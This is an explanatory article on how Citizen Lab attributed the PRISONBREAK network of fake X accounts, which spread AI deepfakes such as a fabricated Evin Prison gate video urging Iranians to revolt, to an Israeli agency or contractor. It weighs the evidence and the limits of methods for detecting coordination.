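# How Citizen Lab attributed the PRISONBREAK influence network to an Israeli government agency or contractor

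## The report, the network and the war it was tied to

Citizen Lab, a research unit at the University of Toronto, gave the name PRISONBREAK to a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. In an October 2025 report, Citizen Lab's researchers judged that an Israeli government agency, or a private contractor working under close government supervision, most likely ran the network. This explanation best fitted their evidence, but they wrote that they could not attribute the network conclusively.

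The network is an influence operation, an organised effort to shape what an audience believes or does while hiding who is behind it. Its operators regularly used deepfakes, which are video, images or audio made or altered with AI to pass for real. The best-known deepfake appeared to show a bomb hitting the entrance of Evin Prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025. Israeli aircraft did bomb the prison that day, and the video appeared on X while the strikes were still under way. That timing is one of the main reasons the researchers suspected Israeli involvement.

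### Authors and date

The findings come from *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), by Alberto Fittarelli, Maia Scott, Ron Deibert, Marcus Michaelsen and Darren Linvill. It is number 189 in Citizen Lab's series of research reports. Citizen Lab studies digital threats to democracy, human rights and security. It is part of the University of Toronto's Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy and is led by Deibert, a professor there. It had earlier exposed Iranian disinformation, and the authors present PRISONBREAK as the other side of the same contest.

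Linvill is the only author from outside Toronto. He co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in the United States, where his team found the first 37 accounts and referred them to Citizen Lab. The hub also gave the investigators bulk access to X data through an authorised third-party platform. Both institutions therefore support the findings, but Clemson's involvement is not an independent check on them.

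The PDF of the report is dated 2 October 2025, which is a better date to use than the 14 October given on the current web page. That page lists the authors in a different order, as Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), but the findings are the same in both versions. The report was public before 14 October, because the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) had posted about it on his blog by 7 October, in *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran*.

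A third date, April 2026, seems to come from press retelling. International Business Times UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* embeds social media posts from 21 April 2026, at least one of them about a separate project called "Generative AI for Good", but its account of PRISONBREAK summarises the October 2025 report and gives the October date. The confusion matters a little because Israel and the United States began new airstrikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), and those strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader whom many PRISONBREAK posts attack. Citizen Lab's report covers only the earlier war and the months around it.

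### The Twelve-Day War and Evin Prison

That earlier war, which most accounts call the Twelve-Day War, began on 13 June 2025. Israel attacked military sites, nuclear facilities and infrastructure in Iran and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran responded with ballistic missiles and drones. The United States joined on 22 June by bombing three Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then carried out a limited strike on an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June, though Human Rights Watch dates the end of the war to 25 June.

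Israel said it aimed to degrade Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities. But it soon also targeted oil facilities and the state broadcaster in Tehran, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly called on Iranians to stand up to their rulers. It was therefore unclear during the war whether Israel also wanted to bring down the Iranian government. The question is relevant to PRISONBREAK because the network's posts pushed for that outcome.

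The war killed far more people in Iran than in Israel. An Iranian government spokesperson put the dead in Iran at 1,062, while HRANA, a US-based Iranian rights group, counted 1,190, at least 436 of them civilians. Israel's foreign ministry reported 30 civilians killed in Israel. These figures appear in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025), which is mainly an investigation of the bombing of Evin Prison on 23 June.

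Evin is Iran's best-known political prison. The Shah's secret police opened it in the 1970s, according to Israel National News. Since the 1979 revolution, the Islamic Republic has used it to hold dissidents, many of whom have described torture and long solitary confinement. It also holds foreigners and dual nationals whom the government uses as bargaining chips. At the time of the attack, it held between 1,500 and 2,000 people, including human rights defenders, protesters and members of religious minorities, according to Amnesty International's *Iran*.

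Human Rights Watch used satellite images, videos and witness accounts to place the strikes between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. Tehran time. They came during visiting hours, with no known warning, and damaged buildings hundreds of metres apart, including the main entrance, the visitation hall, the medical clinic and several wards. Iranian officials said 80 people died. The dead included prison staff, prisoners, visiting relatives and people who lived nearby.

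Israel acknowledged the attack within hours. In its evening briefing, the Israeli military (IDF, 2025) described a "targeted strike" on the "notorious" prison, which it called "a symbol of oppression for the Iranian people". It also alleged that Iran carried out intelligence work against Israel inside the complex, and said it had carried out the strike in a precise manner to limit harm to the prisoners. Defence Minister Israel Katz listed Evin among the "government repression bodies" under attack. Human Rights Watch found no evidence of a military target there and called the strikes an apparent war crime. In March 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Israeli military had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking a civilian object. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran’s Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026)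 reproduces the mission's statement in full.

Israel's own description of the target is relevant to the question of who ran the X accounts, although the legal argument is a separate matter. Israel presented the strike on Evin as a blow against a symbol of oppression, which gave it a political message that a strike on a missile base would not need. The operators of PRISONBREAK were sending Iranians much the same message at the same hour. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, since many Iranians with no connection to Israel also regard Evin as a symbol of oppression.

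### What the accounts posted

Almost all of the accounts were created in 2023, but they did very little until January 2025. They were still active when the report came out. Their theme throughout was the fall of the Islamic Republic, which the operators linked to different grievances and events, switching every few days during the war.

On 13 June, as the first Israeli bombs fell, the operators posted at least nine items that seemed to show order breaking down in Iran, such as a military vehicle on fire and armed men on a Tehran rooftop. Fittarelli and colleagues could not verify any of this footage. They write in their main account that AI may have produced some of it. In a later caption they describe the same day's videos as likely AI-generated, but the more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

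Two days later, the accounts tried to set off a run on the banks. They told followers to withdraw their money from cash machines, accused the government of stealing it so that officials could escape, and called for an uprising. At least two of the posts had videos of long queues that turned into riots. In one, a person in the queue blurs and loses shape, a common flaw in AI-generated video.

The operators also impersonated BBC Persian, the BBC's Persian-language service. On 16 June an account posted what looked like a screenshot of a BBC Persian article reporting that 90 members of the regime had fled the country. The caption claimed that the BBC had deleted the article within five minutes, which would explain why readers could not find it. Later in June, two videos appeared under the BBC Persian name, one of which included the Evin deepfake. The BBC told Citizen Lab that it had made none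 of this material.

From 20 to 22 June the accounts asked Iranians to go out on their balconies at 8 p.m. and shout "Death to Khamenei". The operators were adapting an established form of protest in Iran, shouting slogans from home at night. They posted at least nine videos of people supposedly taking part, which drew between 20,000 and 60,000 views each, far more than the network's posts usually got. Some of the videos were old or doctored. In three cases the accounts claimed that a clip showed their own neighbourhood, though unrelated accounts had posted the same footage days earlier. One of the three clips came from VOA Farsi, the Persian service of the US-funded Voice of America. In another video the picture loops several times while the sound, which appears to come from the VOA clip, runs on. These techniques need only ordinary editing software, so the network did not rely entirely on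 AI.

When the strikes hit Evin, the accounts announced the bombing, posted the deepfake of the prison entrance, and within the hour were telling people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, assuring them that the area was now safe. Nobody is known to have answered the call, and Iranian security forces took control of the site that afternoon. After the ceasefire on 24 June, the accounts cast doubt on the truce, and some posed as Iranians who had not received their salaries.

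Over the summer the operators moved on to Iran's water and electricity shortages, which were real. The country was in its fifth year of drought, and in July officials warned that Tehran could run out of water within weeks. Some posts repeated what an Iranian water expert had said about the capital's reservoirs. Others were cartoonish, such as an AI video of Khamenei stealing water from a baby.

The most elaborate item of this period was an AI-generated music video of "Baraye", a song by the Iranian singer Shervin Hajipour that became an anthem of the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022 and 2023. In the video, which the accounts shared in August 2025, Hajipour and two other singers, Mehdi Yarrahi and Toomaj Salehi, appeared to perform the song together with new words that called for revolution and complained about the water crisis. The video attributed to them a call to revolt that they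 had not made. All three men live in Iran and have been in prison for supporting the protests, and a court had previously sentenced Salehi to death, though the sentence was later overturned. The forgery was somewhat careless. A second Hajipour walks backwards through one scene, and Salehi's neck tattoo appears twice in one shot and is missing from another.

The network seems to have drawn little attention. The song had 466 views on YouTube when Citizen Lab checked. Most of the posts that called people to Evin drew almost no response, although one reached 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. The operators pushed posts into X Communities, the platform's discussion groups, and the researchers suspect they may also have paid for promotion, so even the larger view counts are a poor measure of real interest. The counts also don't show how many viewers were in Iran, where the government shut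 down the internet during the June hostilities. The deepfake of the prison entrance drew much more attention, and several international news outlets republished it as real.

### Two questions

Attribution is a reasoned judgement about who operates a covert activity. For a network like PRISONBREAK, it involves two questions. The first is whether the same people run the accounts under false identities. The second is who those people are and who they work for. Researchers can be very confident that the answer to the first is yes and still have only a probable answer to the second, which is roughly what happened here.

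The evidence that the accounts belong together is public on X. Anyone with enough time and data can compare when the accounts were opened, what hours they post, which software they use and how often they repeat one another. Fittarelli and colleagues made this comparison, which does not require knowing any operator's name, and concluded "with high confidence" that the network is coordinated and inauthentic, and almost certainly the work of a professional team.

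Identifying the operators requires evidence that links an account to a person, an office or a payment, and outsiders can see very little of it. The email addresses the researchers had, for example, were partly masked, and they say they could not confirm who was responsible because they lacked such identifying data. They relied instead on circumstantial evidence, mainly who could have known about the Evin strikes in advance and who stood to gain from a revolt.

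The accounts posted mostly during Middle Eastern office hours. This is strong evidence against a spontaneous movement, because real Iranians who were angry at their government would be unlikely to keep to a shared working day. But the hours fit an office in Israel no better than one in several neighbouring countries, so they are only weak evidence that the network was run from Israel.

Contractors also make attribution harder, because the people who run the accounts may not be the people who ordered the work. Private Israeli firms have sold covert influence campaigns before. The report mentions two, Team Jorge and Archimedes Group, which served clients around the world and advertised present or past ties to Israeli intelligence. In CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*, David Agranovich, who works on covert campaigns at Meta,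 describes such services as "hiding the client who's behind them". If a firm did run PRISONBREAK, identifying its staff would not establish who paid them. Citizen Lab's conclusion allows for either an agency working on its own or a contractor under its supervision, and does not identify the agency or firm.

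## How the accounts were shown to be fake and run together

The investigation began at Clemson University, where Darren Linvill's team picked out 37 X accounts that resembled one another in five ways:

- They posted during the same hours of the day.
- They posted through X's website (labelled "Twitter Web App"), which is less common than posting from a phone app.
- They had stolen profile pictures that did not identify anyone, and their biographies gave no identifying details.
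- They spread the same content, down to identical strings of hashtags.
- All of them dated from 2023, and almost all stayed silent until January 2025.

By publication the list had grown to 53 accounts. Fittarelli and colleagues call these accounts "confirmed" but do not explain what test an account had to pass to join the list. If they found the later accounts by looking for the same habits as the first 37, the whole list would be expected to share those habits, and statistics showing that it does would prove less. Evidence not used to select the accounts, such as the email addresses behind them, is a better check.

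The investigators collected some of their data by hand, taking creation dates, biographies, follower lists, user names, pictures and partly hidden email addresses from the public profiles. They also saved posts with their images and videos, and listed the links the accounts had shared. They used Clemson's bulk access to X for counts across the whole network. They then looked for patterns in hashtags, links and posting times, and used network-analysis software to study how the accounts were connected. They published percentages and charts, but not the underlying dataset or the total number of posts, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculations from the report alone.

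### Email addresses and creation dates

About half of the accounts had registered with email addresses that appear to share a single domain, which the researchers could see only in masked form, as @b********.***. KarNiloufar, the account that posted the Evin deepfake, was one of them. The pattern does not fit Gmail, Outlook or Hotmail, and btinternet.com is one letter too long. The researchers could not identify the domain, and this is one of the main gaps in the attribution. They suggest that the domain may be obscure or privately owned.

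This is probably the best evidence that the accounts have a common origin. People who share a political opinion have no reason to share a little-known email provider, and the email domain was not one of the five traits that Linvill's team started from. But the mask shows only the domain's first letter and length, so two different domains could look the same, although that would be an odd coincidence across some 25 accounts. The researchers also do not say which providers the other half used.

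A common origin also doesn't prove a common operator, because some businesses open social media accounts in bulk and sell them. If such a business registered this batch, the domain would lead investigators to the seller, who might know little about the buyer.

The creation dates also suggest that the accounts were made in batches. Of the 53 accounts in the published list, 19 joined X between February and June 2023, none in July, 23 in August and nine in September. Only one joined later that year, in December.

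The accounts then did almost nothing for more than a year. Posts from before 2025 make up about 0.5% of the network's estimated total, and all of them were reposts of other people's material. The accounts began to publish original content only in January 2025. Dozens of accounts that real people had opened and forgotten would not normally become active in the same month and start calling for the same revolution. Fittarelli and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been following a specific instruction.

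The accounts' long silence is good evidence of coordination, but not of when the operation began. The operators may have opened the accounts in 2023 and kept them in reserve, since an older account looks more credible than a new one. They could also have bought old accounts at the end of 2024, in which case the 2023 dates would not indicate when the campaign was planned.

### Posting hours

The network's activity followed a regular daily pattern. The table lists the times of the main changes in UTC and in local time in Iran and Israel.

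| Change in activity | UTC | Tehran | Israel in summer | Israel in winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins to rise | 6 a.m. | 9:30 a.m. | 9 a.m. | 8 a.m. |
| Rises sharply | 7 a.m. | 10:30 a.m. | 10 a.m. | 9 a.m. |
| Begins to fall | 3 p.m. | 6:30 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| Nearly stops | 9 p.m. | 12:30 a.m. | midnight | 11 p.m. |

Fittarelli and colleagues read this as the working day of a professional team, and say it is inconsistent with real users who post spontaneously at random times. The comparison with real users is weak, because people in one country mostly sleep at the same time and so don't post at random times either. *Disinformation Warfare* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018) compared Russian troll accounts with randomly chosen Twitter users and found a daily rhythm in both groups.

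The evening drop is stronger evidence, because the network's activity began to fall at about 6:30 p.m. Tehran time, when people with ordinary jobs would have more time to use X. This pattern fits paid work better than spontaneous protest.

The operators usually kept office hours, but they posted in the evening when it suited their story. The report links to archived copies of the videos that supposedly showed Iranians shouting from their balconies, and the timestamps in those links show when the posts went out. Four accounts each posted one of these videos between 5:18 and 5:33 p.m. UTC on 20, 21 and 23 June. That is around 9 p.m. in Tehran, about an hour after the time set for the shouting.

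The posting hours are weak evidence of where the operators were. They fit UTC+3 slightly better than Iran's UTC+3:30, but an office that starts half an hour late could produce the same difference. UTC+3 is also the time in Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Kenya and western Russia, among others. Zannettou and colleagues were more careful with a similar pattern. They already knew that the accounts they studied had ties to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts for the Russian government. Those accounts were busiest between 2 and 3 p.m. UTC, late afternoon in Moscow, and the researchers concluded only that this "does not rule out" posting from Russia. PRISONBREAK's hours likewise do not rule out posting from Israel.

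Israel is on UTC+2 in winter and UTC+3 in summer. In 2025 its clocks changed on 28 March, more than two months after the network became active, and the published chart combines posts from before and after the change. Separating them would be a useful test, because staff who start work at 9 a.m. in Israel would begin at 7 a.m. UTC in February and 6 a.m. UTC in April, while staff in Tehran, Baghdad or Riyadh, where the clocks do not change, would show no such shift. The two-step rise in the chart, first at 6 and then at 7, may come partly from mixing the two seasons, but people starting work at different times would produce the same shape. Even a clear shift would not single out Israel, since Lebanon, Cyprus and Greece change their clocks within days of it.

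The days on which the accounts posted could also help indicate where the operators worked. Most Israeli offices close on Friday and Saturday, while in Iran Friday is the main day of rest and Saturday has traditionally been a working day. A network that regularly stopped posting on Saturdays would therefore look less like one run from an office in Tehran, though several Arab countries also take Friday and Saturday off. Fittarelli and colleagues give no breakdown by day. The quieter weeks between February and May would be a better period to test than the war itself, because teams may work through weekends in an emergency, and at least one account posted a chanting video on Saturday 21 June. None of these tests would be decisive, because operators can schedule posts in advance or deliberately keep Tehran hours.

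### Desktop posting and profile photos

The researchers estimate that at least 75% of the network's posts came through X's website on a desktop computer. X does not show the name of the posting application on the page, but anyone can find it in the data X sends to a web browser when a post is opened. Most people use X on their phones, so this much desktop use suggests that staff at workstations ran the accounts, each managing one or more.

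As precedent, Citizen Lab's report links to The Conversation's *Propaganda-spewing Russian trolls act differently online from regular people*, a short article about the Russian accounts that Zannettou and colleagues studied. Their full paper has the figures for ordinary users that Citizen Lab's report lacks. They compared about 27,000 tweets from some 1,000 troll accounts with 96,000 tweets from the same number of random users who posted at a similar rate. The trolls sent 50.1% of their tweets from Twitter's website, compared with 6.1% for the random users.

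That eightfold gap shrinks once TweetDeck is included. People also tended to use TweetDeck, a dashboard for managing accounts, at a desk. The random users sent another 32.6% of their tweets through it, compared with 8.3% for the trolls. Adding those tweets brings the totals to 58.4% for the trolls and 38.7% for the random users. The tweets also date from 2016 and 2017, and few of them can have come from Iranians. A better comparison for PRISONBREAK's 75% would be a figure for Persian-language political accounts in 2025, but nobody has published one.

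In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) tested this signal on 26 past operations, each paired with ordinary accounts that had discussed similar topics. Adding the posting application to a detection method that already used hashtags, links and reposts produced a "modest but consistent" improvement. They also found operators who disguised the signal by giving their own software names such as "Twitter for Android". PRISONBREAK's operators seem not to have done this, since a team that wanted to pass for ordinary Iranians would have more reason to imitate a phone than a desktop. According to Pote and colleagues, X has since removed application data from the access it sells to researchers, so outsiders must now get it in other ways, such as inspecting posts in a browser.

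The profile photos are weaker evidence. Thirty of the 53 accounts use a picture that partly or completely hides the person's face. Reverse image searches found a large majority of the pictures on Pinterest, an image-sharing site, and two on stock photo sites, including the portrait used by the account jamsheidrezvani.

Influence operations often use pictures like these, but so do real dissidents. An Iranian who calls for the overthrow of the government under their own name and face risks prison, so a dissident may well obscure their photo or borrow one from Pinterest. Borrowed photos show that the accounts concealed who was behind them, but that person could still have been an angry Iranian.

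Some accounts posted recycled protest videos and claimed to have filmed them in their own neighbourhoods. This is better evidence of false identity, because someone hiding their identity only to stay safe would have no need to make that false claim.

### How the accounts promoted one another

Nearly all of the accounts reshared posts from others in the network, especially posts that probably used AI. At least seven reposted Sepideh7895's video of chanting, which used borrowed sound. At least nine reposted, quoted or replied to azad_leylaas's posts with AI-generated pictures of Khamenei in an ambulance. To a casual reader, this would look like several Iranians independently sharing the same news.

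The operators also posted in X Communities, where they could reach people who already opposed the government. Three of the groups they used were political: the Constitutionalist Association (2,900 members), the Iranian Youth Union (6,700), and a group named after Jina Mahsa Amini (5,400), whose death in custody set off the 2022 protests. A fourth, with 17,600 members, was a Persian-language "Follow Back" group, whose members promise to follow one another. A new account can gain followers quickly in such a group even if nobody is interested in its posts.

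In other posts, the accounts tagged BBC Persian, VOA Farsi and the exile broadcasters Iran International and Manoto, apparently to get journalists to pick up the videos. The researchers also suspect that some of the accounts resharing the network's posts were purchased engagement accounts, which repost or like content for pay. These same accounts promoted @TelAviv_Tehran, a separate account that the researchers suspect of working with the network.

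Genuine activists use some of these methods openly, such as joining groups, tagging journalists and sharing their friends' posts. Mutual resharing is stronger evidence here because the accounts had no visible history with one another. They had been almost silent until January 2025, and then dozens of them began to promote the same edited videos.

### How reliable such signals are

Researchers commonly use signs like these to identify coordination. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), a study of coordinated campaigns in an earlier war, lists identical text, posting times and shared hashtags and links among them. Recent tests of how well these signs work show the risk of relying on resemblance alone.

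Busy accounts resemble one another even when they aren't coordinated. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) calculated how similar two accounts would be by chance, given how much each one posts and how popular the shared material is. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had about equally similar hashtag use. Chance would produce so close a match less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. PRISONBREAK's accounts used identical strings of hashtags, which is harder to explain by chance than a few shared popular tags, but Citizen Lab's report doesn't calculate how likely such a match would be by chance.

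Shared hours have a similar weakness. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) examined 26 known operations and seven kinds of activity, such as reposting the same post or using the same hashtag. The operation's accounts acted together closely enough for a computer to detect the group easily in 84% of cases when the paper treated every pattern in timing as suspicious, in 54% when it allowed for each account's normal daily routine, and in 36% when it allowed instead for the popularity of the material. The paper also found that software will pick out a tight cluster of similar accounts in almost any dataset, whether or not the cluster is the operation.

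Comparing suspect accounts with ordinary users can overturn a finding of coordination. Earlier researchers had reported that thirteen governments were coordinating their influence operations on Twitter. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) compared the governments' accounts with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. In 197 tests, they found no statistically significant sign of coordination between states. Accounts from different countries had looked connected partly because they were discussing the same topics as everyone else. Fittarelli and colleagues published no comparison group of this kind, such as real Iranian opposition accounts that became active in the same months.

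The usual remedy is to combine several signals. In theory, according to Iannucci and colleagues, if an operation leaves several independent traces of equal strength, the strength needed in each is divided by the square root of their number, so four traces would halve it. In practice the gain was smaller, partly because accounts in an operation do different jobs and most pairs of accounts overlap in only one or two kinds of activity.

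Combining signals also helped Silva and colleagues, but unevenly. They scored their methods from 0 to 1, with 0.5 equal to guessing, and their best method averaged about 0.75 over nine operations. It scored 1 on a Venezuelan operation but 0.34 on one of the Iranian ones, where six of their eight methods did worse than guessing.

The report's five headline indicators for PRISONBREAK (email domain, dormancy, posting hours, desktop use and profile photos) may share causes, so they are weaker evidence than five independent indicators would be. A single bulk supplier of accounts could explain the email domain, the clustered creation dates and perhaps the profile photos. One office could explain both the posting hours and the desktop use.

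Still, the poor scores in these studies do not apply directly to Citizen Lab's work, because the computers had a harder task. They had to find hidden accounts among thousands using little more than what people share and when. The studies also rely largely on the same archive of operations that Twitter took down years ago. Citizen Lab and Clemson had a few dozen accounts and could read the posts. The shared email domain and the false claims about home-filmed videos are specific facts about these accounts, so they need much less statistical support than a similarity score.

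### Two errors in the account list

The published material has two small inconsistencies, both of which also appear in the web version of the report by Fittarelli and colleagues. The text dates all the confirmed accounts to between February and December 2023, but the appendix gives February 2025 for one of them, NPiruzi. This may be a typo for February 2023, when two other accounts on the list joined. If the date is right, the operators added at least one account after the campaign began, and only 52 of the 53 accounts date from 2023.

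The second concerns nnikafaz43, which the report names as the PRISONBREAK account behind the recycled VOA Farsi clip. It is missing from the list of 53 accounts. Either Citizen Lab left it off by mistake and the network has at least 54 accounts, or Citizen Lab wrongly attributed an outside account to the network. If the account is not part of the network, only two of the report's three examples of recycled "neighbourhood" footage remain.

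Neither error changes the finding, because none of the main indicators depends on a single account. Removing NPiruzi would barely change the percentages, and nnikafaz43 is not in the list. The errors do suggest that nobody checked the appendix line by line against the text, and anyone who reuses the list should correct them.

### High confidence, but no named operator

Fittarelli and colleagues concluded from these indicators, with high confidence, that the network is coordinated and inauthentic. That judgement is well supported. If the accounts were genuine, dozens of unconnected Iranians would have had to open them in the same few months, many using the same obscure email provider, then wait until January 2025 to begin sharing the same doctored videos. A comparison group would have made the case more complete, but would be very unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

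The researchers are probably also right that a professional team ran the accounts, but that claim relies more on the posting hours and the desktop use, which are less distinctive. A professional team also would not have to work for a government, since a well-funded exile group with paid staff could keep office hours, work at desktop computers and buy accounts in bulk.

This evidence therefore cannot be used to identify the operator. It would look much the same if the staff worked for an Israeli agency, a contractor in Cyprus or another government in the region. To identify a likely sponsor, the researchers needed evidence that would look different depending on who was responsible. They found most of it in the posts about Evin Prison on 23 June.

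## What the timing of the Evin Prison posts shows

Fittarelli and colleagues argue that the operators of PRISONBREAK knew in advance that Israel would bomb Evin Prison. If this is right, the list of possible operators is short, because few people outside the Israeli military and government would have known the target beforehand. The argument depends on the exact order of events on 23 June, down to the minute.

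The times in the table are in Tehran time. The strike times come from Human Rights Watch. The post times come from Fittarelli and colleagues, with seconds added from the posts' ID numbers where possible.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | First strike on the prison |
| 11:52:36 | The account kavehhhame announces an explosion at Evin |
| 12:05:43 | KarNiloufar, the network's oldest account, posts the fake video of the gate |
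| 12:06:37 | An account outside the network posts the first genuine video that the researchers found on X |
| 12:09 | Another network account claims to have heard the explosions |
| 12:18 | Last strike |
| 12:36 | The network begins telling people to go to Evin and free the prisoners |
| 13:05:34 | KarNiloufar posts a second, edited video with the same call |
| 13:21 | Israel's defence minister confirms the strike on X |

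Someone could have written the first of these posts without knowing about the attack in advance. By 11:52 Israel had been bombing the prison for 35 minutes, and anyone nearby could have heard the explosions and told others. The case for foreknowledge therefore depends on the two videos.

Press accounts have often made the reaction look faster than it was. International Business Times UK's 2026 retelling gives the fake video's time as 11:52, confusing it with the earlier written announcement. The operators had about 13 minutes longer to make the video than that time implies. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* reported in June 2025, before Human Rights Watch had published its timings, that the video appeared within minutes of the attack. It appeared about 49 minutes after the first strike, though within minutes of some later strikes.

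*Israel and Iran Usher In New Era of Psychological Warfare* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that posts in Persian foreshadowed the attack hours beforehand and urged Iranians to come and free the prisoners. If correct, this would almost settle the matter, but the article names no account and gives no time for any such post. In the timeline that Citizen Lab published that October, the network does not mention an explosion at Evin before 11:52 or call on anyone to free the prisoners before 12:36. Darren Linvill, whom the newspaper interviewed, co-wrote that timeline and would have had every reason to include earlier posts. Unless someone produces such posts, it is safer to rely on the October timeline.

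### The three days before the strike

Fittarelli and colleagues counted 23 posts in the network's balcony-chanting campaign of 20 to 22 June, which they describe as an apparent build-up to the Evin video. The campaign and the video are certainly connected, because the post that announced the explosion at 11:52 carried the campaign's hashtag, "8 o'clock cry", and came from an account that had promoted the chanting the night before.

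The shared hashtag suggests that one team handled both the chanting campaign and the Evin posts, but not that it planned them together. The researchers cite no post from those three days that mentions the prison. The accounts were still posting chanting videos at about 9 p.m. on 23 June, nearly nine hours after the bombing. It seems more likely that the chanting campaign was already running and the operators added the news from Evin to it.

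Posts from the build-up suggest that the operators were outside Iran. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) reports that by 18 June the Iranian government had imposed a near-total internet blackout on much of the country, including Tehran, and that some connections returned only on 21 June. Yet on the evening of 20 June, at least two PRISONBREAK accounts posted videos of chanting that they presented as their own recordings. A few Iranians can get around a shutdown with satellite equipment, but accounts that keep posting during one are more likely to be run from another country. This makes a home-grown Iranian movement less likely, though it does not point to Israel in particular.

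### Reading the time from a post's ID

Anyone can check when a post appeared on X, because each post's ID number contains the time. Twitter introduced this format, called Snowflake, in 2010. In binary, the last 22 digits of an ID identify the system that issued it and hold a running count. The digits before them give the number of milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. Dividing an ID by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder gives that number.

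To find the gap between two posts, subtract one ID from the other and divide the result by 4,194,304. The links in Citizen Lab's report contain the IDs needed to compare the fake video with the first genuine one:

- ID of the first genuine video: 1937067257240191352
- ID of the fake video: 1937067028885770497
- Difference: 228,354,420,855
- Difference divided by 4,194,304: about 54,444 milliseconds

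The fake video therefore came 54.4 seconds before the genuine one. A spreadsheet may round off the last four digits of each ID, but this changes the calculated gap by less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

The method also gives the right time of day. It counts milliseconds from 01:42:54.657 UTC on 4 November 2010. Dividing the fake video's ID by 4,194,304 gives 461,832,768,651 milliseconds, which puts the post at 08:35:43 UTC on 23 June 2025, or 12:05:43 in Tehran. This matches the timestamp in X's own data to the second, as a screenshot in Fittarelli and colleagues' report shows. By the same calculation, the network's first post about the explosion came 13 minutes and 6 seconds before the fake video, and the second video came 59 minutes and 51 seconds after it.

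The 54-second lead is weak evidence of foreknowledge. The genuine video is only the first that the researchers could find on X, and it appeared 49 minutes into the attack. Other footage may well have circulated earlier on Telegram or WhatsApp. Iran's internet was only partly working, so real witnesses would have been slower to upload video than a team abroad with a good connection. The lead does show that the operators did not make their clip in response to that particular video.

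A post's ID also does not show when someone made the video. X gives each uploaded video file its own ID in the same format, which would show when the operators uploaded the clip, but Fittarelli and colleagues do not report it. An upload before 11:17 would be close to proof that the operators had prepared the clip in advance. If they uploaded it just before 12:05, that would prove much less, since they could have made it days earlier and kept it on a computer.

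### How the gate video was made

The fake video is a six-second black-and-white clip that looks like security camera footage of the prison entrance. The gate explodes just before the two-second mark. Taouk and Hair (2025), reporting for ABC News in Australia, noticed that the straight lines of a door then wobble unnaturally, and that a label in the corner reads "CAMERA 07" in English, although the camera is supposed to be in Iran.

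The best evidence against the clip's authenticity is an older photograph of the entrance. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found it in a Persian-language Voice of America article from May 2023 and traced it to an X post from January 2023, which was probably its source. The photo matches the clip down to the missing tiles on the left of the entrance and the shrubs in the lower right corner. The shrubs are bare, as they would be in winter, but photographs taken at the prison after the strike show trees and bushes in full leaf.

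Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought someone had probably fed this photo to an image-to-video generator, which turns a single picture into a short video that begins with it. That would explain the match that GetReal, the deepfake-detection company Farid co-founded, found between the photo and the clip's first frame. But Farid told Taouk and Hair that the video's quality was too poor for a proper forensic analysis.

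The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network of experts run by the human rights group WITNESS, also judged that AI had probably produced the clip. Alimardani and Gregory, who both work for WITNESS, trace the still image to an article from 2021, while DW gives the date as 2023. The discrepancy does not affect the main finding, since both dates are well before the war.

The bare shrubs alone make it practically certain that the clip is not security footage from 23 June. It is very likely, but less certain, that AI produced it. Citizen Lab's report simply calls the clip AI-generated, which is a little firmer than the wording of the specialists who examined it.

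Many newsrooms believed the clip, partly because the strike was real and had wrecked the entrance, and partly because Israel's foreign minister had shared it. The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD were among those that used it and later deleted it, according to DW. Almost two and a half days after KarNiloufar posted the video, BBC Persian called it fabricated. The ID of BBC Persian's post dates that post to 11:16 p.m. Tehran time on 25 June.

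### Whether the operators needed advance notice

Fittarelli and colleagues take the timing of the gate video as evidence that the operation was premeditated. The operators showed the correct target while Israeli aircraft were still attacking it, and half an hour later they used the attack to call for an uprising. A team that knew the target could have made the clip beforehand and posted it once the bombing began. Linvill told The New York Times that the video was a striking example of "the coordination between kinetic and psychological warfare".

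The clip was probably made in a way that required no footage of the attack or knowledge of the prison, which weakens this argument. Someone had to find a photo that had been online for two years, run it through a generator, turn the result black and white, add a camera label and post it. Commercial image-to-video tools in mid-2025 usually returned a clip of this length within a few minutes. Someone who heard of the bombing soon after 11:17 would have had time for several failed attempts before 12:05. Even if they learned of it only when the network first posted, at 11:52, they could have finished in the remaining 13 minutes, though with little time to spare.

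PRISONBREAK's operators could also have worked quickly, because they already had the tools and some practice. They had been posting videos that were probably AI-generated since at least 15 June. Farid told CBS News that recent advances had made realistic video easier to create and share quickly. In the same article, Linvill said that AI was doing what older technology could already do, but "cheaper, faster, and at greater scale".

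The choice of target is harder to explain without a leak, but it does not require one either. The entrance is the part of Evin that the public sees, and pictures of it are easy to find online. A story about freeing prisoners also needs a broken gate. A Tehran resident who sent WITNESS genuine footage of the smoke that day wrote "They are trying to open Evin", so at least one onlooker had the idea independently of the network.

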